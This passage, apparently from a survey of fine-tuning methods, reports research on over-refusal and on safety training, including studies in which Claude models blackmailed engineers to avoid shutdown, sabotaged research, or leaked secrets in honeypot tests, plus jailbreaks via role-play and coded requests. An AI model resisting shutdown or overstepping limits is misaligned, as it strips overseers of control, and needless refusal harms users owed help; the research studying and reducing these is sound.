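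The "money" result is weaker than it looks because compliance with those questions fell in all five models. It fell from 60 percent to 36 percent in the model where "money" was the chosen word and to 42 percent in each of the other four, a difference of only three questions out of 50.

The main finding held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It also appeared without training. When Kim and Kim added two safety demonstrations to a URIAL prompt, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with 52 percent of harmless XSTest prompts if the demonstrations had both parts and 81 percent if they had only rationales.

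### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Even with better answers, the safety examples still contain only harmful prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of a harmful prompt is usually harmless. Its example is a request for help making a video with fake customer testimonials. The phrase "Can you help me", the mention of making a video and the product endorsement are all ordinary, but during training they appear together with a refusal. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

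The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose original safety training had been removed. Before fine-tuning, this model refused 4 percent of the rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When general harmless demonstrations made up four fifths of the loss weight, it still refused 71 percent, though only 45 percent of the versions that GPT-4o had moved furthest from the original wording.

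The remedy follows from the diagnosis. The rewritten prompts can themselves serve as training data if they come with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model, in percent:

| Harmless training data | Ordinary chat requests refused | School mathematics problems refused | Difficult lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
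|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| About 22,000 from Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

Training on the matched examples prevented far more false refusals with about a ninetieth of the data. However, the model also complied with more harmful requests, and difficult lookalikes remained a serious problem. When the harmless prompts were less similar to the harmful ones, the model handled harmful requests more safely but refused many more ordinary ones.

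The advantage of matched data may be smaller in a normal setup, because the training here was evidently much harsher than in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. The model here refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems, which means it was broken, while scores on ordinary tests hardly changed in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. The researchers also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal phrased differently would have counted as an answer, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

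Adding arbitrary lookalikes seems to help much less. Lu and colleagues put harmless XSTest prompts into the SFT data, then tested the models on XSTest itself. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose only from 66 to 74 percent, even though it had trained on those prompts. On OR-Bench, a different set of lookalikes, its compliance rose from 34 to 53 percent, but Llama-3-8B's stayed at 59. One likely reason the gains were smaller than Xue and colleagues' is that the XSTest prompts were not matched to the harmful prompts in the training data, so many of the actual refusal triggers went uncorrected.

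Lu and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless prompts further by adding a stage before SFT that separates the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 93 percent of the XSTest prompts and 71 percent of those in OR-Bench, and its safety score stayed almost the same (94 percent instead of 95). A judge liked its ordinary answers slightly less than those of the model without this stage. The OR-Bench figure is more informative because XSTest was again part of the training data.

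Matching can also mean matching the style of a prompt. Some people try to get around a model's safety training by wrapping a harmful request in a story or a role-play. In Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, SFT on prompts of this kind made Llama-3-8B-Instruct much harder to trick, but also raised its refusal rate on harmless role-play prompts from about a fifth to about four fifths. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts with the same kind of framing lowered that rate to 30–51 percent. It also raised the rate of harmful answers on the main safety test from 2–3 percent to 5–8 percent, still below the original model's 11.5 percent.

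In the eviction examples, a landlord wants to cut off his tenant's heating so that she will leave. A matched example could come from another landlord, who needs to turn off a tenant's heating while an engineer replaces the boiler. This prompt has nearly all the same words as the harmful one but deserves a practical answer. Training on a thousand questions about recipes would do little to stop the model from refusing it.

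### Safe completions

All of these methods still classify requests as either harmful or harmless, but many requests are for information that can serve a good purpose or a bad one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a technical question about setting off fireworks by remote control. OpenAI's o3, which had been through refusal training, answered the question in full when it was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. Judging a request by its wording can therefore make a model less safe as well as less helpful.

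OpenAI's alternative is to judge the answer instead of the request. Its announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes the aim as giving the most helpful answer that stays within the company's safety limits. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first model trained this way. On the neutrally worded fireworks question, it withheld the figures, explained why, and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. It also offered to write a checklist of questions for a supplier.

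SFT comes first in this training. A reasoning model receives a safety-related prompt together with OpenAI's written policy for that type of request, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model that can also see the policy removes unsafe answers. The finished demonstration leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the new model has to learn to reason from it unaided. This much comes from an earlier OpenAI method, in which the model chose only between complying and refusing. For safe completions, the answers follow one of three patterns:

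- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a general answer without operational detail, when the policy restricts a subject but does not forbid it
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, when no part of the request is safe to fulfil

The answer to the landlord who asked about heating is an example of the last pattern. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the policy calls for a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

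RL then refines this behaviour. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request is very helpful but clearly breaks the policy, so $h = 1$, $s = 0$ and the reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ it receives 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and offers a lawful alternative might receive 0.6. An answer must therefore be both safe and helpful to receive a high reward. Minor violations lower the reward without reducing it to 0, so the worst answers are corrected most strongly.

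To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. On prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30 percent of the time. In automatic grading on a wider set of prompts, safety improved mainly on requests with unclear intent. It got slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the team thinks the additional failures were less serious.

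Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, mostly because the refusals were better. On the grading scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets the lowest score, and one with useful safe alternatives can get a 3. The training rewarded these same qualities, so some improvement on that scale was almost guaranteed. The human reviewers did not use the scale, so their preference is stronger evidence.

The new models' unsafe answers were usually less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to safe completions, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

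*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in the same direction, with developers using both SFT and RL to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. It is less clear how much of the improvement SFT can deliver alone, because Yuan and colleagues changed both stages at once in their controlled experiment. They say the main innovation is in the RL reward. A developer using only SFT can still write demonstrations in the three patterns, but each demonstration shows one acceptable answer, whereas the reward can be used to compare several attempts at the same borderline request and favour the most helpful safe one.

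## Safety tuning with reasons and principles

A refusal demonstration shows a model what to do with a request but not why. If a model learns to refuse a landlord who wants to cut off his tenant's heating, it may have learned to obey housing law, to protect people from harm, or just to refuse requests about cutting off heating. All three lessons produce the same answer to the landlord, but they lead to different behaviour if a letting agency gives the model control of its email and smart thermostats and tells it to reduce rent arrears. Nobody has asked the model to cut off the heating, so a model that learned only to refuse such requests might switch it off itself.

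Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, a model with access to a company's email learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction in which AIs behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

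A model that fails in a new situation may still have the knowledge it needs. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* tested refusal-trained models on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The results were much safer when only the best of several answers to each prompt was kept. Some improvement is inevitable with this method, but the results show that the models could produce safe answers, though not reliably. Developers have tried to make safe answers more reliable by training models on reasons and written principles as well as correct actions.

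### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles to produce safety demonstrations without asking people to write the answers or label harmful ones. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Given a second instruction to remove the harmful content, it rewrites the answer to advise against hacking and warn of legal trouble. The demonstration contains only the original request and the revised answer.

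Each pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, expresses a principle. The team wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and picked one at random for each revision. They put answers to 182,831 prompts through four rounds of revision. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

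The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores, though the team expected it to make the answers more varied. Critiques helped small models, but large models did about as well when they revised their answers without a critique. The critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the process easier to inspect.

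Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the original assistant, but also less helpful. A model trained with RL on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness did better than the fine-tuned model on both. The supervised stage was mainly a starting point for the team's own RL stage, in which a model judged which of two answers better followed a principle. This RL stage reduced harmfulness much further.

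Even a narrow set of these demonstrations can make a model safer across a broad range of harms. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, repeated the supervised stage on Mistral 7B once for each of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. They trained each model on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. When the safety examples all concerned harassment, or all concerned illegal acts, the model became safer on a general benchmark, including in a category of harm that had been filtered out of its training data. The choice of constitution affected how far the improvement spread, and the ranking of the four changed between broad and narrow training data. The benchmark consists of harmful requests, so it does not test what a model does when it discovers a harmful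 option by itself.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce the answers but leaves the principles out of the training data, so the model has to infer them from the answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that trains the model on the content of the safety policy as well as the answers.

OpenAI later reused the SFT stage for safe completions. A model writes reasoning traces and answers with the safety policy in its prompt. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and uses these traces and answers to train a model that has had no safety training. Each trace refers to the policy and applies it to the request, so the loss covers those steps as well as the final answer. RL follows, with a judge model that is given the policy.

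In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells it not to print the decoded text. The message asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find its owner. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, cites the policy against helping people break the law, and identifies the code as a trick before refusing. A model trained only to react to alarming words might have missed the request, because the prompt contained none in readable form.

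OpenAI reports that o1 resisted adversarial prompts better than GPT-4o and gave fewer false refusals on XSTest. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

Other researchers have built open datasets of this kind. *STAR-1* (2025) matched 41,000 instructions with written policies for eight categories of harm, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 respond to the instructions, and selected about 1,000 examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used the full set of 41,000 instructions to train six models of up to 14 billion parameters on the reasoning of stronger models.

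The students learned to reason about safety, but sometimes still gave an unsafe answer after reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had failed. A student's internal state was also closer to that of the original model, from which it had been trained, when it answered unsafely. Picking the answer whose internal state differed most from the original model's reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced general ability. SFT on reasoning traces had apparently added a safer way of answering without removing the old one.

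### Correct actions and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues compared demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. This model was pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have learned about the test from that publication. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of honeypot, scenarios that offer the model a tempting but unethical option, in this case blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The rate was 22 percent before further training.

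The team tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical method. SFT on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent.

They then changed how the assistant wrote its answers by adding a paragraph to the system prompt while generating transcripts. The paragraph described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves final decisions to humans. They removed it before training. The assistant avoided the bait in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it explained its ethical reasons at more length.

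In a transcript without the added paragraph, an AI that assesses damaged boats mostly discusses its goals and its rival's unsafe methods, then rejects sabotage in one sentence. In a transcript with the paragraph, another AI faces an unfair comparison with a rival system. It reasons that changing the performance data would falsify records, and decides to object through the proper channels. These explanations appeared in the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

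Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent:

| SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
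| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result held when the team cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain it. It is less certain that the reasons alone made the difference, because the added paragraph may also have changed the assistant's behavior in ways other than refusing the bait, such as making it report problems openly. A cleaner test would remove the explanations from otherwise identical transcripts, as Kim and Kim did with refusals.

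### Advice to users facing dilemmas

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a safety test can correct its behavior on the test without correcting it more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The last row of the table comes from data that look much less like the test. In these data, a user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, while the assistant only gives advice. In one example, someone responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The assistant declines to choose a threshold. It asks whether the operators have fixed the cause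 of an earlier automated blackout, and suggests automating only measures that are minor and easy to reverse.

Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The team produced the data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
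2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and make it more realistic.
5. Generate an answer, with an added system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the answer with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite it.

The misbehaviour rate was 2 percent without step 4, which is within the margin of error, and 19 percent without step 6, almost as high as with no training. Advice to other people therefore does not help much by itself, and the quality of the answer matters a lot. This is somewhat surprising, since adding a system prompt was enough for the test-like scenarios, without any rewriting. Perhaps demonstrations so unlike the test need better answers to affect its results.

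The model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario also changed. Models that blackmailed often called blackmail an ethical grey area, then argued that their assigned goal was too important to abandon. After training on advice, the model considered five options, including blackmail, and chose to accept its shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process.

### Teaching the constitution with documents and stories

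Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on the constitution's content. Claude wrote documents about the constitution, or about AIs that follow it, in the style of pretraining text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Anthropic calls training on these documents synthetic document fine-tuning, but it is a form of continued pretraining. The researchers then used a small amount of SFT on ordinary chats so that the models could act as assistants.

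The team compared documents with chat by converting each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. The original documents worked better on tests of factual recall and hallucination, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chats mostly teach it how to use those facts. Training on chat answers full of unfamiliar claims might therefore teach the assistant to make things up, which is also a risk when developers use SFT to add facts about a field.

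The team also used fiction, partly because a narrator can describe a character's motives as well as actions. Just 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The 65 percent starting rate is much higher than the 22 percent in the earlier experiments because it counts only blackmail and comes from a base model with a little generic SFT, not from the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

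About 12,000 more stories showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether this psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

A model can also learn what the constitution contains without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

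The gains from training on documents survived RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with only generic SFT and three that had trained on the constitution documents first, and gave all four the same RL on tasks that reward harmlessness. The three versions trained on documents kept their advantage, and RL improved them further. But this RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating.

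They also warn that their tests cover only certain scenarios, so Opus 4.5's score of zero on the agentic misalignment tests does not guarantee it is safe. The honeypots are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in normal use, because the researchers designed them to provoke misbehaviour. The team says the model may also treat such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the team cannot fully explain why the methods work. Anthropic made many other changes between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement in its released models may not be due to these methods alone.

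### Model Spec Midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to control what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. They trained a base model on documents that discuss the model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave, before SFT on examples of the behaviour.

In their example, the demonstrations express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, that could come from a taste for affordable things, a preference for American culture, or just an opinion about cheese. The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values, then applied SFT to both with the same cheese data. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second became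 more pro-American on economic and cultural questions.

The main experiment tested whether the method also reduces harmful behaviour by agents. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The SFT data consisted of single questions and answers. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. These were the misbehaviour rates:

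| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on reasoning traces and answers | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The middle row uses the SFT stage of deliberative alignment without its RL stage, so it does not represent OpenAI's full method. With the documents, the models needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as much SFT data to reach the same result, but this advantage shrank with more SFT data. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning traces, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents.

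Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules. The explanations and the subrules both reduced misbehaviour. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases. Subrules lowered this to 12 percent and explanations to 2 percent. A model is therefore less likely to misuse a rule when it has learned the rule's purpose.

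The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both in the same data was not enough. It also notes that the researchers had not tested the method against RL and had studied only one form of misalignment.

### Replications and criticism

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), a Google DeepMind team applied both approaches to Gemini 3 Flash. Their four tests involved simulated therapy clients with delusions, agents under pressure to break rules, threats of replacement, and an adversarial questioner. SFT on model-written conversations, mostly advice on difficult problems, improved the model's behaviour on all four. Training on documents improved it on most, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged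 the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

The Google DeepMind team also found critique and rewriting to be the most important stage of data production, which supports Anthropic's result for step 6. They warn that a reasonable answer can become a bad habit if too many demonstrations share it. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

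OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less encouraging. It follows up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reported that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs influences a model's behaviour, an effect that later training weakens but does not remove. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on documents about badly behaved ones. Both copies then went through SFT and RL for reasoning.

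The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On more realistic chat and agent tests, neither copy did consistently better, though the first did better in a blackmail scenario. The documents were about fictional AIs in general and did not explain a spec for the model itself, and the later training included no safety examples, so the experiment does not directly contradict Anthropic's results. But it is evidence that good examples in fiction are not enough.

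Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese data, or simply made it more pro-American or more interested in low prices from the start. Let $T$ be how often a model expresses the value. The combined effect is then

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

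Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 45 percent with cheese data alone, 50 percent with documents alone and 70 percent with both. Adding the separate gains of 5 and 10 points to the original 40 percent gives only 55 percent, so the other 15 points come from the combination. Across six models and two values, this extra effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed it for pro-American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent.

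The main safety result held up better. In their own training runs on Qwen2.5, the misbehaviour rate was 6 percent with documents and SFT, and 44 percent with SFT alone. When they replaced 2 percent of the SFT answers with ones that contradicted the spec, the rates rose to 31 and 65 percent respectively. The documents still reduced misbehaviour, but they did not protect the model from a small number of bad examples.

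Baines and colleagues examined this weakness more closely in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AIs that follow a fair-allocation charter, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The SFT data contained 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same choice. In tests where the policies conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the SFT examples favoured the cheapest crew instead, that figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

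The models only partly followed rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned them on demonstrations that covered five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses only in general terms, without worked examples.

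They also replaced SFT with RL on tasks where both policies earned the same reward. In a model that answered without a reasoning trace, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 points after SFT. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Anthropic's gains persisted through RL that rewarded harmlessness, whereas the RL in this experiment did not reward following the charter over the other policy.

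The trading world is much simpler than real use, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. Their results still give developers good reason to demonstrate every important rule directly, even if the model has read an explanation of it, and to check the rest of the SFT data for examples that reward the opposite behaviour.

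## Combining the uses in one training pipeline

In a released assistant, the rest of the SFT data can run to millions of examples. Researchers usually vary one kind of demonstration at a time, but developers put instructions, specialist subjects, safety examples and much else into a single corpus. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such corpus in unusual detail. The team, at Amazon, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. After SFT, they put the model through seven stages of RL, for reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of agent work and human preferences.

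### Nine million samples, counted two ways

The Rufus-Air corpus has 9.01 million samples and 44.5 billion tokens, all from 17 public datasets. The team wrote no new answers, and other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, had generated many of the existing ones. Masking system messages, user turns and tool output leaves 27.0 billion tokens in the loss, about 61 percent of the total. The last column below shows the average number of trained tokens per sample in each category.

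| Category | Samples | Share of samples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent (tool use) | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,080 |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,060 |
| Science and technology | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,740 |
| Mathematics | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,950 |
| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,360 |
| Coding agent | 549,222 | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,690 |

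The SFT loss gives every trained token the same weight, so mathematics is the largest category in training, even though by sample count this looks like a corpus for training an agent to use tools. Mathematics and coding-agent samples make up 19 percent of the samples but 49 percent of the trained tokens, because they contain long reasoning traces and records of work. One coding-agent sample has about nine times the weight of a general-agent sample. To match the weight of mathematics, the general-agent data would have needed about 3.8 million more samples of the same length.

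The difference between counting samples and counting tokens matters most for short answers. If a developer added 100,000 refusals of 100 tokens each, the refusals would make up 1.1 percent of the samples but only 0.04 percent of the trained tokens. Token counts are a better measure of influence than sample counts, but they are still imperfect, because a token that the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the loss, and a long trace has many of those.

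After SFT alone, the model beat GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's developers had finished training with RL, on four of five tests. It scored 57.8 against 33.6 on IFBench, which checks exact instructions such as word limits, and 90.8 against 84.2 on the 2025 AIME. It did worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (68.2 against 73.9). Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds capabilities and does more than prepare a model for RL. However, the comparison doesn't isolate SFT, because the two versions were trained on different data and some of Amazon's datasets are newer than GLM-4.5-Air.

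Scores on the held-out tests levelled off during the first pass through the data, even though the loss kept falling, from 0.42 at the end of that pass to 0.34 at the end of the third. The team started RL from a version of the model from the second pass. They also removed 4,187 samples that overlapped with their tests, including AIME problems from 2024 copied almost word for word.

### How other developers divide the work

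NVIDIA's corpus for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, is about three times as large by sample count. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists counts for each domain that add up to roughly 26 million samples. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the retailer JD.com, describe their mixtures less precisely.

| Model | SFT runs | Mixture | Instruction following | Safety |
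|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | One | Six categories | No separate SFT category, but its own RL stage | No separate SFT category |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | One | About 40% chat, 20% mathematics, 20% code | 791,000 samples, then the first RL stage | 4,000 samples |
| Motif 3 | Several stages with different mixtures | Shares not published | In SFT, then RL for a chat specialist | RL for the same chat specialist |
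| JoyAI-LLM Flash | One | About 30% code and agent work | In SFT, then in preference training | In SFT, then in preference training |

JD.com does not specify whether its 30 percent refers to samples or tokens, and a category's share can differ greatly between the two. In Rufus-Air, code and the two agent categories together make up 54 percent of samples and 50 percent of trained tokens, but coding-agent data alone makes up 6 percent of samples and 20 percent of trained tokens.

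These SFT mixtures contain very little safety data, if they include any. NVIDIA's 4,000 safety samples are about 0.015 percent of the corpus, while Bianchi and colleagues recommended about 3 percent. Because a few hundred examples worked in their experiments, 4,000 may be enough, but NVIDIA's benchmark table includes no safety test to show this. Motif and JD.com return to safety after SFT. Motif trains a chat specialist with RL, using many harmful requests alongside harmless ones that the model should help with. JD.com uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

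Instruction following also gets a second round of training. SFT left Rufus-Air clearly weak at it. Just before its instruction-following stage, the model scored 31.1 on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation. RL on 14,000 single requests and 13,000 conversations raised the score to 55.8.

None of the four lists a separate SFT category for law or medicine. Their specialist data are mostly mathematics, science and code, where a program can often check the answer. Motif instead added legal and financial text to pretraining, which is sensible because SFT teaches new facts poorly.

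Some experimental evidence supports mixing the different types of training data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, compared training on general data first and agent data second with training on both throughout. Mixing them produced better results on agent tasks, and training on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools. An agent still has to follow instructions and reason, and it can apparently lose some of that skill when its training no longer includes ordinary requests.

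### Reasoning traces and records of tool use

Many of the tokens in these corpora belong to two kinds of demonstration that were rare in the FLAN collections. In the first, the target contains a reasoning trace before the answer. The loss covers each step, so a trace that skips the difficult part trains the model to skip it too. The trace also has to reach a correct answer. For programming problems with tests, Yang and colleagues kept only traces that ended in working code. Where they had no tests, they generally preferred longer traces, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis. LIMO also favoured longer traces, though a long trace can still be wrong.

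Too many long traces can damage the other uses of fine-tuning. According to *ZGCM-1*, raising their share too far made the model wordy and worse at following instructions, so the team adjusted the mixture until the model kept both skills. The team also trained the model on direct answers without traces, so that users could choose between the two modes. In both *ZGCM-1* and *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, adding traces to the training data also improved the direct answers.

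The second kind of demonstration records a model using tools. Suppose a landlord asks for the earliest date on which he can go to court if he serves a four-month notice today. The model searches the official guidance, sends a calculator today's date in the wrong format, gets an error message, corrects the format and answers. The loss covers the model's reasoning, its search, its two calls to the calculator and its final answer. It excludes the landlord's question, the guidance page, the error message and the calculator's result, though the model reads these as context.

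Tool results need masking because real tools will supply them. A model trained to predict the guidance page could learn to write its own version of the page instead of waiting for the search. The records must also keep each step in order. For Rufus-Air, the team treated a whole chain of thoughts, calls and results as one example and ended it only where the model stopped calling tools. They removed the reasoning from earlier parts of the conversation and masked the rest of those parts. Format also matters, since agents in the *ZGCM-1* experiments did substantially worse when the tool definitions in training differed from those in use.

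A training example in which every tool call succeeds gives the model no practice at recovering from errors. JD.com's team therefore let DeepSeek-V3.2 solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter that returned error messages, so the model could debug its code and try again, up to a limit of 20 calls. They discarded attempts that never finished. If the loss covers everything the model writes, it also trains the model on the faulty code. Developers can prevent this by masking the failed calls.

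Motif looked for errors more deliberately. It first trained a preliminary model, found where that model's failed attempts tended to go wrong, and created similar situations with a corrected next action. It then discarded the preliminary model and trained a new one from the base model on the enlarged corpus. For software engineering, Motif kept only records whose code passed the tests. It also removed records in which the model had found the official solution online, because these would pass any test but teach the model to look up the answer.

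### DeepSeek-R1: SFT between rounds of RL

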